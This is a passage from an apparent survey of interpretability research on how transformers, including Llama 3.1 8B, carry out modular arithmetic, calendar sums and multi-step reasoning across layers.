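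Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with two to four layers. At each depth, at most about 12% of the networks had embeddings that met their strict test for circles. The researchers left the rest largely unexplained.

Hampton, Khan and Khan tested the widest range of depths in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (November 2026), using transformers with 1 to 12 layers and with 16. They trained ten ordinary networks at each depth to add modulo 113 and counted how many passed 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 50,000 passes. Two of the ten one-layer networks did, compared with at least eight of ten at every other depth and all ten at 16 layers. Extra depth evidently made the task easier to learn, even though one layer can do it. But the experiment did not identify the algorithms the networks learned, so a 16-layer network might do the addition in one layer or spread it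 over many.

Hampton and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks to multiply modulo 113, using a modified design that keeps internal vectors at a fixed length. All ten succeeded, so a single layer can apparently square a number and take the remainder. Rotation could explain this too, because for a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one particular number, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. A network that worked this way would never compute the ordinary product. For example, to multiply 5 by 4 modulo 7, it could use the fact that 5 equals 3⁵ and 4 equals 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. The powers of 3 repeat every six, so this equals 3³, or 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

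### A transformer built to divide

In trained networks, researchers have to infer what each layer does. In the seven-layer transformer that Merrill and Sabharwal designed by hand to divide whole numbers, they know it from the start. Suppose the modulus is 12 and the number to divide, 14, is stored at position 20. The right quotient is 1 and the right remainder is 2. The layers work as follows:

1. Each position divides its own position number by 12 and checks whether the result is a whole number. Position 12 passes, so it marks itself as a multiple and stores the quotient 1.
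2. Each position copies the quotient from the nearest multiple at or before it. Position 14 copies the 1 from position 12.
3. Each position stores the numbers of the two positions before it.
4. Each position compares its quotient with the quotients at those two positions. Position 14 matches both 13 and 12.
5. Each position counts the positions up to and including itself that share its quotient, leaving out the first. For position 14, these are 13 and 14. Attention can average but not count, so position 13 supplies a 1 and position 14 a 0. The average is ½, which normalisation converts into the remainder 2.
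6. Position 20 attends to position 14 and copies its quotient and remainder.
7. The last layer erases the values that are no longer needed.

The effect of an edit follows from this design:

| When the researcher edits | Edit | Quotient | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | Modulus from 12 to 5, at every position | 2 | 4 |
| Between layers 1 and 2 | Quotient at position 12, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
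| Between layers 4 and 5 | Second comparison at position 14, from "same" to "different" | 1 | 1 |
| Between layers 5 and 6 | Quotient at position 14, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Between layers 5 and 6 | Remainder at position 14, from 2 to 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Between layers 5 and 6 | Remainder at position 20, from 8 to 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Between layers 5 and 6 | Number stored at position 20, from 14 to 15 | 1 | 3 |
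| After layer 6 | Remainder at position 14, from 2 to 7 | 1 | 2 |
| After layer 6 | Copied remainder at position 20, from 2 to 7 | 1 | 7 |

The 8 at position 20 can mislead a probe because it is the remainder of the position number, 20, and does not affect the answer.

Changes to the inputs also stop affecting the result at different layers. Only layer 1 uses the modulus, so changing it later has no effect. Changing the number 14 still affects the result until layer 6, because the first five layers do not use it. They build a table of quotients and remainders for every position, and layer 6 looks up the entry for 14. A researcher who found that edits to the 14 worked until layer 6 might conclude that the division happens there, although the earlier layers have already done most of the computation.

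### What carries over to large language models

The warning against equating steps with layers applies to models of any size, because one layer of a large model contains the same kinds of components as these small networks. Fourier features also appear in at least one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, restricted most of a one-layer network's weights to −1 and +1 and still found a similar, though noisier, set of Fourier frequencies.

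The way these networks handle the modulus is harder to transfer. They were trained with the modulus fixed at 113, and the frequencies in their weights depend on it. A language model asked for 842² mod 910 has to read the modulus from the prompt, and circles for 910 are of no direct use if the next question uses 911. The model therefore needs either many sets of circles or a different method. The hand-built transformer accepts any modulus, but it relies on attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions and on layers that can select exactly which stored values to read. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist but don't show that training would find them.

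The small networks are also unusually simple because they learn a single task, with one token per number, and training with a penalty on large weights removes most of what is unnecessary for the task. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits. In their network, the output matrix reads the MLP's result directly, whereas in a 32-layer model, many later layers can change or overwrite a value that an early layer computed.

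## How Llama 3.1 8B adds months and hours

Llama 3.1 8B forms an ordinary sum, which the small networks never do because their circles wrap round at the one modulus they learned. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then turns 14 into February, all in a single forward pass. Feucht and colleagues showed this with a series of interventions, and theirs is the clearest account so far of a language model doing modular arithmetic in the two textbook steps.

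Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, as well as plain sums of numbers up to 100. It got 97.2% of the sums right but only 65.3% of the month questions. On the month questions, it was always correct when the starting month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but accuracy fell to 68.1% for totals from 13 to 24 and 30.8% for totals from 25 to 36. This pattern hints that the model does not move around a ring of months, because it would then be as accurate on four months after November as on four months after January.

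Feucht and colleagues number the 32 layers from 0 to 31, as Mamidanna and colleagues do in *All for One*, so layer 18 is the nineteenth block. The most important change happens inside that block, between its attention and the end of its MLP.

### Where the month and the offset meet

Copying whole states between runs shows roughly where the model holds the offset and the day at each layer. Suppose the model is working on "five days after Thursday", and a researcher replaces the last position's state with the one from "two days after Monday". When Feucht and colleagues made replacements of this kind at layer 15, the model combined the new offset with the old day 81% of the time, which here gives Saturday. At that depth, the last position held the offset but not yet the day. Replacing the state at the day's own token still changed the answer up to about layer 17 and had no effect afterwards,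 so an attention head in layer 18 presumably copies the day to the last position.

Because the offset reaches the last position first, copying the whole state there can't change the day or month alone, so the researchers turned to DAS. For each task and depth, they trained it on 3,584 pairs of questions that the model answers correctly and tested it on 512 more. At layer 18, the best subspaces gave these interchange intervention accuracies:

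| Task | First input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For plain sums, the "first input" and "offset" are the two numbers. The subspaces are small, with 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and at most 16 for the rest, out of 4,096. Feucht and colleagues report above 95% accuracy for the inputs of the calendar and clock questions, which slightly overstates the accuracy for months and hours. The abrupt change across a single MLP matters more. Just before it, a researcher can swap the starting month without changing the offset. Just after it, the accuracy of that swap falls by about 80 percentage points, and the researcher can swap the output instead.

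Copying the whole state also transfers the answer from about layer 18 onwards, which supports the result for the output.

### A sum or an answer?

When a patch from "six months after August" makes the model answer February, it may have carried over either the intermediate sum, 14, or the final answer, February. To tell which, Feucht and colleagues changed the second step, as in the test described earlier for 842² mod 910. They patched into plain addition, which has no second step. They copied the state from a month question into a prompt such as "3+5=", within a subspace that combined the ones DAS had found for the two tasks. The model should then answer "14" if the patch carried the sum, and "February" or perhaps "2" if it carried the final answer.

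At layer 18, the model produced the unwrapped sum in over 60% of cases, and the patch never raised the probability of any month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both stand for September. The 60% includes cases where the model produced 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that because month questions never involve sums that large, the model may leave the hundreds digit unspecified and take it from the addition prompt.

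The same patch also shows where many of the model's mistakes occur. For example, the model gets the month twenty months after October wrong. The answer is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying the state into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

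Patching in the other direction tests whether later layers convert a sum into a month. If they do, copying the state from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer February. At layer 18, the model answered February rather than 14 about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Across all three tasks, the success rate was at least 40%. So later layers work out the month from a sum, even one from a prompt that mentions no months. This is the strongest of the four earlier claims about a site, that changing an intermediate value makes the later layers redo the second step.

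Weekdays fit the pattern less well. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday states into addition prompts, the results were four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. After they corrected for this offset, patching worked reasonably well in both directions. But in a different experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday day 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

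If the model adds numbers, the ring of months should play no part in the addition. Probes support this: they detected the ring at the month's own token in every layer, but did not detect it reliably at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the layer 18 MLP had combined the inputs. The search covered only the five directions in which the states vary most, so a fainter ring could exist at the last position in earlier layers.

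### Circles for ordinary numbers

Llama still uses circles for the addition, but their periods suit decimal numbers instead of the calendar. Probes trained on plain sums found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the same probes picked out circles in the month, weekday and hour questions. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a shorter account of the same research from the company where several of the researchers work, describes the addition as a set of small problems that the model solves in parallel, one on each circle. For August plus six, four of them look like this, with 2 added for comparison:

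| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum, 14 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 |

The numbers 14 and 2 would be the same point on a circle of period 12, as 9 and 2 were in the example modulo 7. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are different points on every circle except the one for odd and even. The model can therefore represent 14 as a separate intermediate value, which a later step has to turn into February.

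The decimal circles were unsurprising because Levy and Geva had already found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2024). They could often change a number as intended by moving one digit five places round its circle. Their probes failed to recover the exact value of a number directly.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles matter by steering with them. To replace the sum in a month question with a target n′, they computed the angle θ_T = 2πn′/T for each period T and set the state to

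h̃ = h + Σ_T [(α r_T sin θ_T − s_T) w_sin,T + (α r_T cos θ_T − c_T) w_cos,T].

Here s_T and c_T are the state's coordinates on the circle, as measured by the probes, r_T is its distance from the centre, and the w's are the probe directions scaled to length 1. The formula replaces the old point with a new one at the angle for n′. With α = 1, the new point would be as far from the centre as the old one. In "four months after March", for example, moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

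On average, this steering worked for all the tasks, but only with α = 10, which pushes the state ten times further out than the model does. The results were also uneven across prompts. "Seven months after January" responded to most targets, while "three months after January" hardly responded at all. Feucht and colleagues take this to mean that the circles at layer 18 don't fully override what later layers compute, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". States that far from normal may also influence the output through routes the model doesn't usually use. The targets for months ran only from 1 to 12, so the steering set the sum but didn't require the model to wrap a new one. The evidence for the second step comes from the patches between tasks.

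Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, give another reason not to assume that the circles are all layer 18 contributes. They extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, on which the model scores 36.3%, and trained a small set of additional weights on sums up to 24. Ordinary training on the right answers raised the score to 71.9%. Training the weights only to move the layer 18 states for the month and the offset towards ideal decimal circles, without using the answers, raised it to 73.3%.

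In both cases, the circles became cleaner. But when Todd and colleagues copied the cleaner circles for the month and offset into the original model, its score rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than copying random directions. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. The circles may have been copied too late, since circles for the inputs have little effect once the layer 18 MLP has used them. Or the training may have improved something outside the circles.

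### Twenty-eight neurons

The addition itself depends on a very small part of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues looked for MLP neurons whose output points largely into the subspace that DAS had found for the sum. Only 28 passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The researchers then set either these 28 or all the others in the layer to zero. For offsets within one cycle, and for plain sums, the model's accuracy was:

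| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) repeats the test on plain sums and reports almost the same fall, from 94.3% to 23.6%. The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the answer, but the model has other ways to reach one. Without these neurons, it still gets half the hour questions right, compared with about 4% by guessing.

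Adding angles requires products of a term for one number with a term for the other, as in the one-layer "clock" algorithm. Llama's MLPs can form such products directly, because each neuron takes two readings of the state and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h).

The vectors g and u are the neuron's weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds mainly to the starting hour and the other mainly to the offset. For example, in one neuron with period 5, the first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5.

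Computing the sum takes more than one neuron, even on one circle. Each neuron pushes the state in a fixed direction on the circle for its own period, and the pushes add up to a vector that points towards the correct angle. Two neurons handle odd and even numbers, and removing only these two moves probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. This suggests that the small circles separate neighbouring numbers, such as 14 from 13 and 15, when the larger circles place them close together.

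The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. When only those neurons remained, most of the new errors in plain addition came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

### From 14 to February

Much less is known about the second step. Feucht and colleagues hypothesise that the model takes the remainder and looks up the month, but they did not investigate how the later layers do this. The model does not seem to use a general method for finding remainders. When they asked it questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", it did poorly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. For those three values, it did worse than on the corresponding weekday, month and hour questions, even when the sums covered the same range.

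A learned table mapping numbers to months would explain this pattern. "Month 14" would appear less often in the training text than "month 2", and "month 30" hardly ever, so accuracy should fall as the sum grows, as it does. Training experiments by Todd and colleagues also support this explanation. After training on sums up to 24, the model improved most on those sums and on the next cycle, from 25 to 36, and less on larger sums. But this evidence is indirect, and the model could make similar errors if it subtracted 12 by a rough method that becomes unreliable when repeated.

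To add months, the model first uses a process that works for any small sum. If it then converts the sum to a month using a table for that familiar cycle, it has nothing comparable for a modulus of 910. In that case, for a question such as 842² mod 910, an edit that correctly sets the square to 708,964 would leave the model with a number it can't reduce.

### Three numbers at the last position

The months experiments don't show whether layer 18 matters only for calendar questions. Mamidanna and colleagues studied ordinary arithmetic by removing as much of the model's computation as they could. In the restricted Llama described earlier, a waiting stage (layers 0 to 14) is followed by a transfer stage (layers 15 and 16), after which the last position computes without further information from other positions. On A + B + C, the restricted model had a faithfulness of 0.995, meaning that it reproduced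 99.5% of the full model's correct answers.

Extending the waiting stage by one layer or cutting the transfer to a single layer makes performance collapse. The researchers confirmed that these layers matter in the full model by blocking attention from the last position to every other token except the start marker, one layer at a time. Blocking it at layer 15 damaged performance on every task they tried, and blocking it at layer 16 did so on all but two.

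Very few attention heads are needed to carry information from the numbers. When Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 from the full model, it still scored 98.8% on A + B + C. Of the remaining five, one in layer 16 attends to the first number, and two in layer 15 attend to the second and third.

The restricted model computes A + B + C almost as well as the unrestricted model, even though no position except the last receives information about more than one number. It therefore can't store A + B at B's position and add C later, which would be a natural way to split the problem into two steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the last position adds the three numbers in two stages or all at once. If it does compute A + B first, a researcher should look for that sum at the last position, after layer 15 or 16.

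The result is weaker for other operations:

- For multiplication, faithfulness is 0.710 in Llama 3 8B and 0.503 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the months experiments. About half of the products that Llama 3.1 8B normally gets right therefore depend on something the restriction removes. Since squaring is a multiplication, this is a warning against assuming that 842² follows the same route as a sum.
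- For A + B, faithfulness is 0.854 and 0.771, lower than for three numbers. The wording seems to be responsible, since in Llama 3 8B it reaches 1.000 when the prompt begins "The sum of".
- For A − B + C, faithfulness is 0.312 in Llama 3 8B, which itself answers only 29.6% of these questions correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 97.7% of them correctly, it is 0.967.

The restricted model fails almost completely on stories and computer code, but Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, find that Llama mostly does the arithmetic in them the same way as in symbols. They ranked the MLP neurons in layers 16 and above by their effect on the answer, separately for symbols, stories and code, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Then they took questions that Llama 3 8B got right as a story or as code but wrong in symbols, and copied these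 neurons' values at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Stories and code probably require extra computation to bring the right numbers to the last position, while the calculation that follows is largely the same.

Naganna and colleagues also trained probes to read the answer from the last position. Accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 for all three formats, one layer after the point where the months experiments locate the sum. It did not peak until layer 29. The logit lens shows the answer clearly only from around layer 24, so a researcher who relied on it would look for the addition several layers too late.

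### One circuit for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B divides addition differently, by digit position, with largely separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They identified these groups by scoring each neuron on how well its activity distinguishes the small sums at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. The edits described earlier changed the units digit as intended in 51% of cases, and the same kind of edit worked for the tens in 33% and for the hundreds in 68.5%.

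These groups handle digits but apparently not carrying. In one test, the base sum was again 347 + 231 = 578, and the new values for the units group came from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a one into the tens. If the units group also controlled the carry, the edit should have changed the answer to 582. It mainly raised the probability of 572 instead, so something else must determine the carry. The decimal circles are one candidate, because a circle of period 100 gives the last two digits together, including any carry from the units. Nobody has yet tested whether the model carries this way.

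Baeumel and colleagues found that the second number reaches the last position at layer 15 and the first number at layer 16. Mamidanna and colleagues report the same layers and the same order for their attention heads. If the two papers numbered layers differently, these results would be one layer apart.

The studies agree less on the size of the circuits. In the digit experiments, an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups, and the edits covered ten layers. Feucht and colleagues needed 28 neurons in a single layer. Part of the gap may come from the problems, since the digit experiments used three-digit results up to 999 and Feucht and colleagues used sums up to 200. The methods also select different kinds of neurons. The scoring in the digit experiments doesn't distinguish neurons that compute a units digit from neurons that only pass it from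 layer 18 to the output, because both respond to the digit equally reliably. The ten-layer edits therefore suggest that later layers keep revising the result, but they don't show that adding a digit takes ten layers. Later revision would also help explain why steering at layer 18 has to be so strong.

Llama's schedule may not hold in other models. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, two older models, Mamidanna and colleagues had to allow nine waiting layers and then seven or eight transfer layers, and faithfulness on A + B was still only 0.620 and 0.647. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied GPT-NeoX-20B, whose last layer they number 44. Attention brings in the numbers at around layers 12 to 19, but the logit lens shows the correct result for larger sums only from about layer 35. Some of that delay may come from the logit lens, as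 it does in Llama. GPT-NeoX-20B gets at most 12% of three-number problems right, apparently because too few of the numbers reach the last position.

### What an edit can change at each depth

For a month question in Llama 3.1 8B, the experiments give this timetable:

| Where the researcher edits | What the edit can change |
|---|---|
| At the month's own token, up to about layer 17 | Starting month |
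| At the last position, after layer 15 | Offset |
| At the last position in layer 18, between attention and MLP | Starting month or offset, separately |
| At the last position, just after the layer 18 MLP | Sum, such as 14 |
| At the last position, from roughly layers 22 to 25 | Answer, such as February |

The last row is the least certain, because it rests mainly on when the ring of months appears. Hour questions provide a more direct test, since both the sum and the answer are numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied states from hour questions into addition prompts, states from the middle layers produced the unwrapped sum (27 for five hours after 22:00), and states from later layers produced the wrapped hour (3).

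Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, observed a similar change with simpler edits in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They changed the starting month by adding the difference between the average states of two months at the month's token, which worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. They changed the answer by adding the difference between the average last-position states for two answers, which worked mainly in the last third. The same pattern appeared for weekdays and clock times.

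The two-step account would explain why edits to the answer start working so late. July is the answer to twelve of the 144 questions, six with a sum of 7 and six with a sum of 19. Just after layer 18, an average over all twelve states mixes two different numbers, so adding it should not move the state cleanly towards either. Once the model has converted both sums to July, the twelve states have July in common, and their average can represent it. An edit at layer 18 can therefore fail because it writes the right answer in a form the model is not yet using.

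The right form at that depth is a number. To make the model answer March, a researcher could write either 15 or 3 just after the layer 18 MLP. The 3 should be more reliable, because the model converts sums up to 12 without error but often fails on larger ones. Writing 3 does the wrapping in advance and leaves the model only the easy part of the second step, so one write can set the final answer several layers before the model would have reached it. If the researcher wrote the 3 any earlier, the sum that the layer 18 MLP adds would interfere with it. The same problem could also affect the solver that Dhanraj and Eliasmith insert at layer 17.

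## Whether successive steps happen at successive depths

When Llama 3.1 8B answers a month question, the sum appears at layer 18 and the month several layers later. A simple argument suggests that every multi-step computation should follow this pattern. A step can use only results that the model has already written, so each step should have its own depth, and a researcher who wants to change a step's result should intervene just after that depth.

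The architecture guarantees the order but nothing else. The argument also assumes that:

- the model computes the intermediate result instead of reaching the answer another way;
- later layers use the result from the place where the researcher finds it;
- the two steps occupy different layers, unlike in the one-layer networks that add modulo 113;
- each step stays at about the same depth from one question to the next.

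### Intermediate answers in the middle layers

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15 tasks, each made of two simpler ones. One task is to find a word's antonym and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The prompt contains five worked examples but never shows the intermediate answer, "slow".

In one experiment, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. When they started at too low a layer, the model couldn't work out the task. When they started somewhat higher, it tended to give an intermediate answer such as "slow", and when they started higher still, it tended to give the full answer. So the model usually picks up one rule from the examples before the other.

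The layer where a model picks up a rule may differ from the layer where it applies it. To see whether the model represents the two rules separately, Yang and colleagues averaged the last position's state over 100 prompts for the combined task. They then copied this average into prompts for only one of the two parts, with no examples, and scored the result as

strength = (accuracy with the patch − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with five examples − accuracy without examples).

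A strength of 1 means the patch helps as much as the examples do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strength averaged 0.66 over six of the tasks, but it was 0.92 for finding antonyms and 0.24 for capitalising. Yang and colleagues used the best layer for each part, so the strengths alone don't show that the two rules sit at different depths.

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to study how the model applied the rules. The intermediate answer ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This fits the argument, although several of these tasks don't require that order. The model could capitalise "fast" first and then find the antonym of "Fast". To name the capital of the last country in a list, it could look up every capital at once, each at its own position, and then pick the last. Yang and colleagues note that they chose tasks with clearly different parts,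 which probably makes the stages easier to separate. On longer, more realistic instructions, Qwen2.5-7B took in formatting requirements mostly between layers 17 and 20, but requirements about tone and content gradually.

Arithmetic is a stricter test, because the order of operations changes the result. To compute 2 + 3 × 3, a model that follows the usual rules multiplies first, getting 9 and then 11. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 8,547 problems of this type, some with brackets. The model solved 4,401 of them, and in 63.6% of those the intermediate result became the logit lens's top token somewhere between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. As with the sum in the month questions, it always reached the top rank after an MLP rather than after attention.

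A linear probe could predict the intermediate result much earlier, right after the first layer. That is probably too early for the model to have finished the calculation. For two digits a and b drawn uniformly from 1 to 9, the linear formula 5a + 5b − 25 accounts for 88% of the variation in their product, so a probe can score well by reading the digits alone. The logit lens result is harder to explain this way, though some of the matches may be coincidences. In 5 + 3 × 1, for example, the intermediate result is 3, which is already in the prompt. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues didn't replace the 9 with another number to see whether the answer changed accordingly, so their results don't show that the model uses the intermediate result.

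### Two-hop questions and back-patching

Much of the research on the order of steps uses two-hop questions, which link two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify John Lennon, the "bridge entity", and then recall Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for both the bridge entity and the answer inside six models. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The second prompt lists short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder that the state replaces. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state encodes him.

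On questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at the last token of the first hop (the end of "Imagine") in 46% of cases, starting at layer 8.9 on average. The answer appeared at the last position of the prompt in 74% of cases, starting at layer 13.5. Biran and colleagues had removed questions that the model could answer without "Imagine" or without "performer", so guessing is a less likely explanation.

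They also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared later on these, at layer 11.9 on average. Perhaps by the time the model has identified Lennon, the layers that could have recalled his spouse have already run. To test this, Biran and colleagues invented back-patching. They saved a state from a late layer, ran the same prompt again and put the saved state into an earlier layer at the same position. A state from layer 20 placed at layer 8, for example, goes through the layers in between a second time. This repaired the following shares of the failures:

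| Model | At the end of the first hop | At the last position |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2% | 61.8% |

A question counts as repaired in these rates if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so some successes may be luck, and the 70B model had many more chances than the 8B model. Choosing the pair also requires knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical method.

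Later experiments suggest that no single pair of layers would do nearly as well. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) applied back-patching to Gemma-2 on words with several meanings. Choosing the best pair for each question improved performance by more than 30%, but no fixed pair matched that. Repeating the process doesn't help either. In the vision-language models of *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), further rounds of back-patching lowered accuracy in all but one combination of task and model, probably because the states drifted further from those the layers processed in training.

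### Final answers that appear first

On longer chains of facts, the final answer often appears at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two, three or four hops to compare the earliest layer at which the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's token with the earliest layer at which the final answer appeared at the last position. In Llama 3 8B, the answer came first in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. On average, the answer to a four-hop question appeared at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, although a model that worked through the facts in order would need three bridge entities before it reached the answer.

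However, a single false match in a low layer can distort this measure, because it records the first layer at which any of several attempts names the entity. Liu and colleagues warn that states from low layers produce noisy text, in which common names such as countries can turn up by chance. When they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the answers to four-hop questions still appeared first, but only barely, at an average layer of 5.8 versus 5.9. In the older GPT-J-6B, the answer to a four-hop question appeared at layer 9.5, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4.

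Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by parallel recall, in which the lower layers retrieve many facts that fit the wording, including possible final answers, and attention in the upper layers selects among them. This seems plausible for a question that asks for a continent, because there are so few that "Europe" could become active at the last position before the model has identified the country.

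Another experiment tested whether these early states affect the answer. It added noise to the subject of the question and copied the resulting activations one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J-6B, replacing low-layer activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, replacing activations at the last few tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing those at the subject. Llama may therefore depend mainly on the path that starts at the subject, even when the answer can be read elsewhere at an earlier layer.

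Parallel recall could also explain the back-patching results. Liu and colleagues suggest that putting a late-layer state into a low layer makes the right answer easier to recall, whether or not the model had found the bridge entity too late. Some repairs would be expected to work under either explanation, so the repair rates can't be used to choose between them.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

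If each step needs its own layers, problems with more steps should use more of the network. Csordás and colleagues tested this in several ways and found little support for it. In one test, they skipped a layer by passing its input on unchanged, and measured how much the contributions of the layers above changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, although it still affected the output. They conclude that the upper layers mostly make separate adjustments to the same prediction instead of building on each other's results.

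They then combined the effects into a depth score,

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later token positions. The score rises when the upper layers matter more. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of hops in factual questions, though they had only 20 examples at each level.

In a third test, Csordás and colleagues erased one token's information by replacing its state at a chosen layer with an average state. In their arithmetic example, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. If the model used each number only when the calculation reached it, the numbers for later steps should have stayed important in higher layers. They take the result as a sign that the models don't break a problem into parts and combine the results.

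The month questions show that this conclusion is too broad. By layer 18, Llama 3.1 8B has both inputs at the last position, so erasing the question's tokens after that layer would not reveal the step from 14 to February. The numbers in A + B + C also arrive together, in layers 15 and 16. A model can gather all its inputs first and then work through the steps at one position. Erasure shows when information leaves its original token, which may be well before the model has finished using it. The depth score has a related limitation, because it does not measure what the upper layers do for the next token.

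Whether successive steps happen at successive depths also depends on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps did use more depth. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem had mostly marginal effects. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024), a model was merely prompted to solve problems without writing the steps, and probes found the first and last results but hardly any in between. In a model trained to work this way, each result began to appear a little deeper than the one before. On five-step problems, that model ran out of layers before the last two steps.

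Other studies of depth disagree, partly because they measure different things. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found no clear increase in effective depth for harder tasks, or for models trained to write long chains of reasoning. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that on multiple-choice questions, the early layers raise the scores of all the valid options and the later layers choose among them. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested models on relational reasoning and found the clearest differences in depth between easy and hard problems after fine-tuning that was not designed to preserve the models' general language ability.

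A larger model doesn't necessarily use its extra layers for extra steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. Qwen 3 32B was an exception to several of their findings, and seemed to start combining information across positions only at around layer 40.

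### Values that a model holds but does not use

These findings conflict less once one separates the values a researcher can read from the values the model uses. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model uses the country without ever writing its name. At a position where the country mattered, replacing only the part of the state that encodes it changed the answer as predicted 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. A probe could also read the country at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole state at that token did not change the answer.

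A researcher who looked only at the last token would therefore find the right value, but not at the position where the model uses it. This may also explain why, at the last position in LLaMA 3 8B's two-hop results, Biran and colleagues first found the answer at layer 13.5 on average but the bridge entity only at layer 14.3. If the model uses the bridge entity at its original position, the copy at the last position can appear later without delaying the answer.

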